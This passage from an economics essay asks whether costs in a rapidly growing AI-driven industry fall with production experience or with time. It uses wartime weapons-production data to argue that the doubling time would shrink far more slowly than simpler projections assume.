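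An industrial explosion would go very differently depending on whether costs fall with production experience or with time. If costs depend on experience, an industry that doubles ten times in four years gets ten doublings' worth of savings in those four years. If they depend on time, because research and improvements elsewhere proceed at their own pace, the extra production brings no extra savings and the doubling time stops shrinking.

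During the Second World War, governments suddenly ordered huge quantities of weapons for reasons unrelated to their falling cost. This provides a rare chance to separate the effect of production experience on costs from the effect of time. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022) did this with American wartime records in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* and found that the two were about equally important.

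If only half of the historical learning rate comes from experience, costs in the example based on Davidson and Hadshar's figures would halve every six doublings instead of every three. Each doubling would take 11% less time than the last, instead of 20% less. To get from yearly to monthly doubling, industry would have to grow about 4 million-fold instead of 2,000-fold. At today's energy use per unit of output, an industry that size would need several hundred times the energy of all the sunlight reaching the Earth. AI researchers might speed up the improvement that comes with time rather than experience, but the wartime data can't show by how much, because human engineers made all of the wartime improvements.
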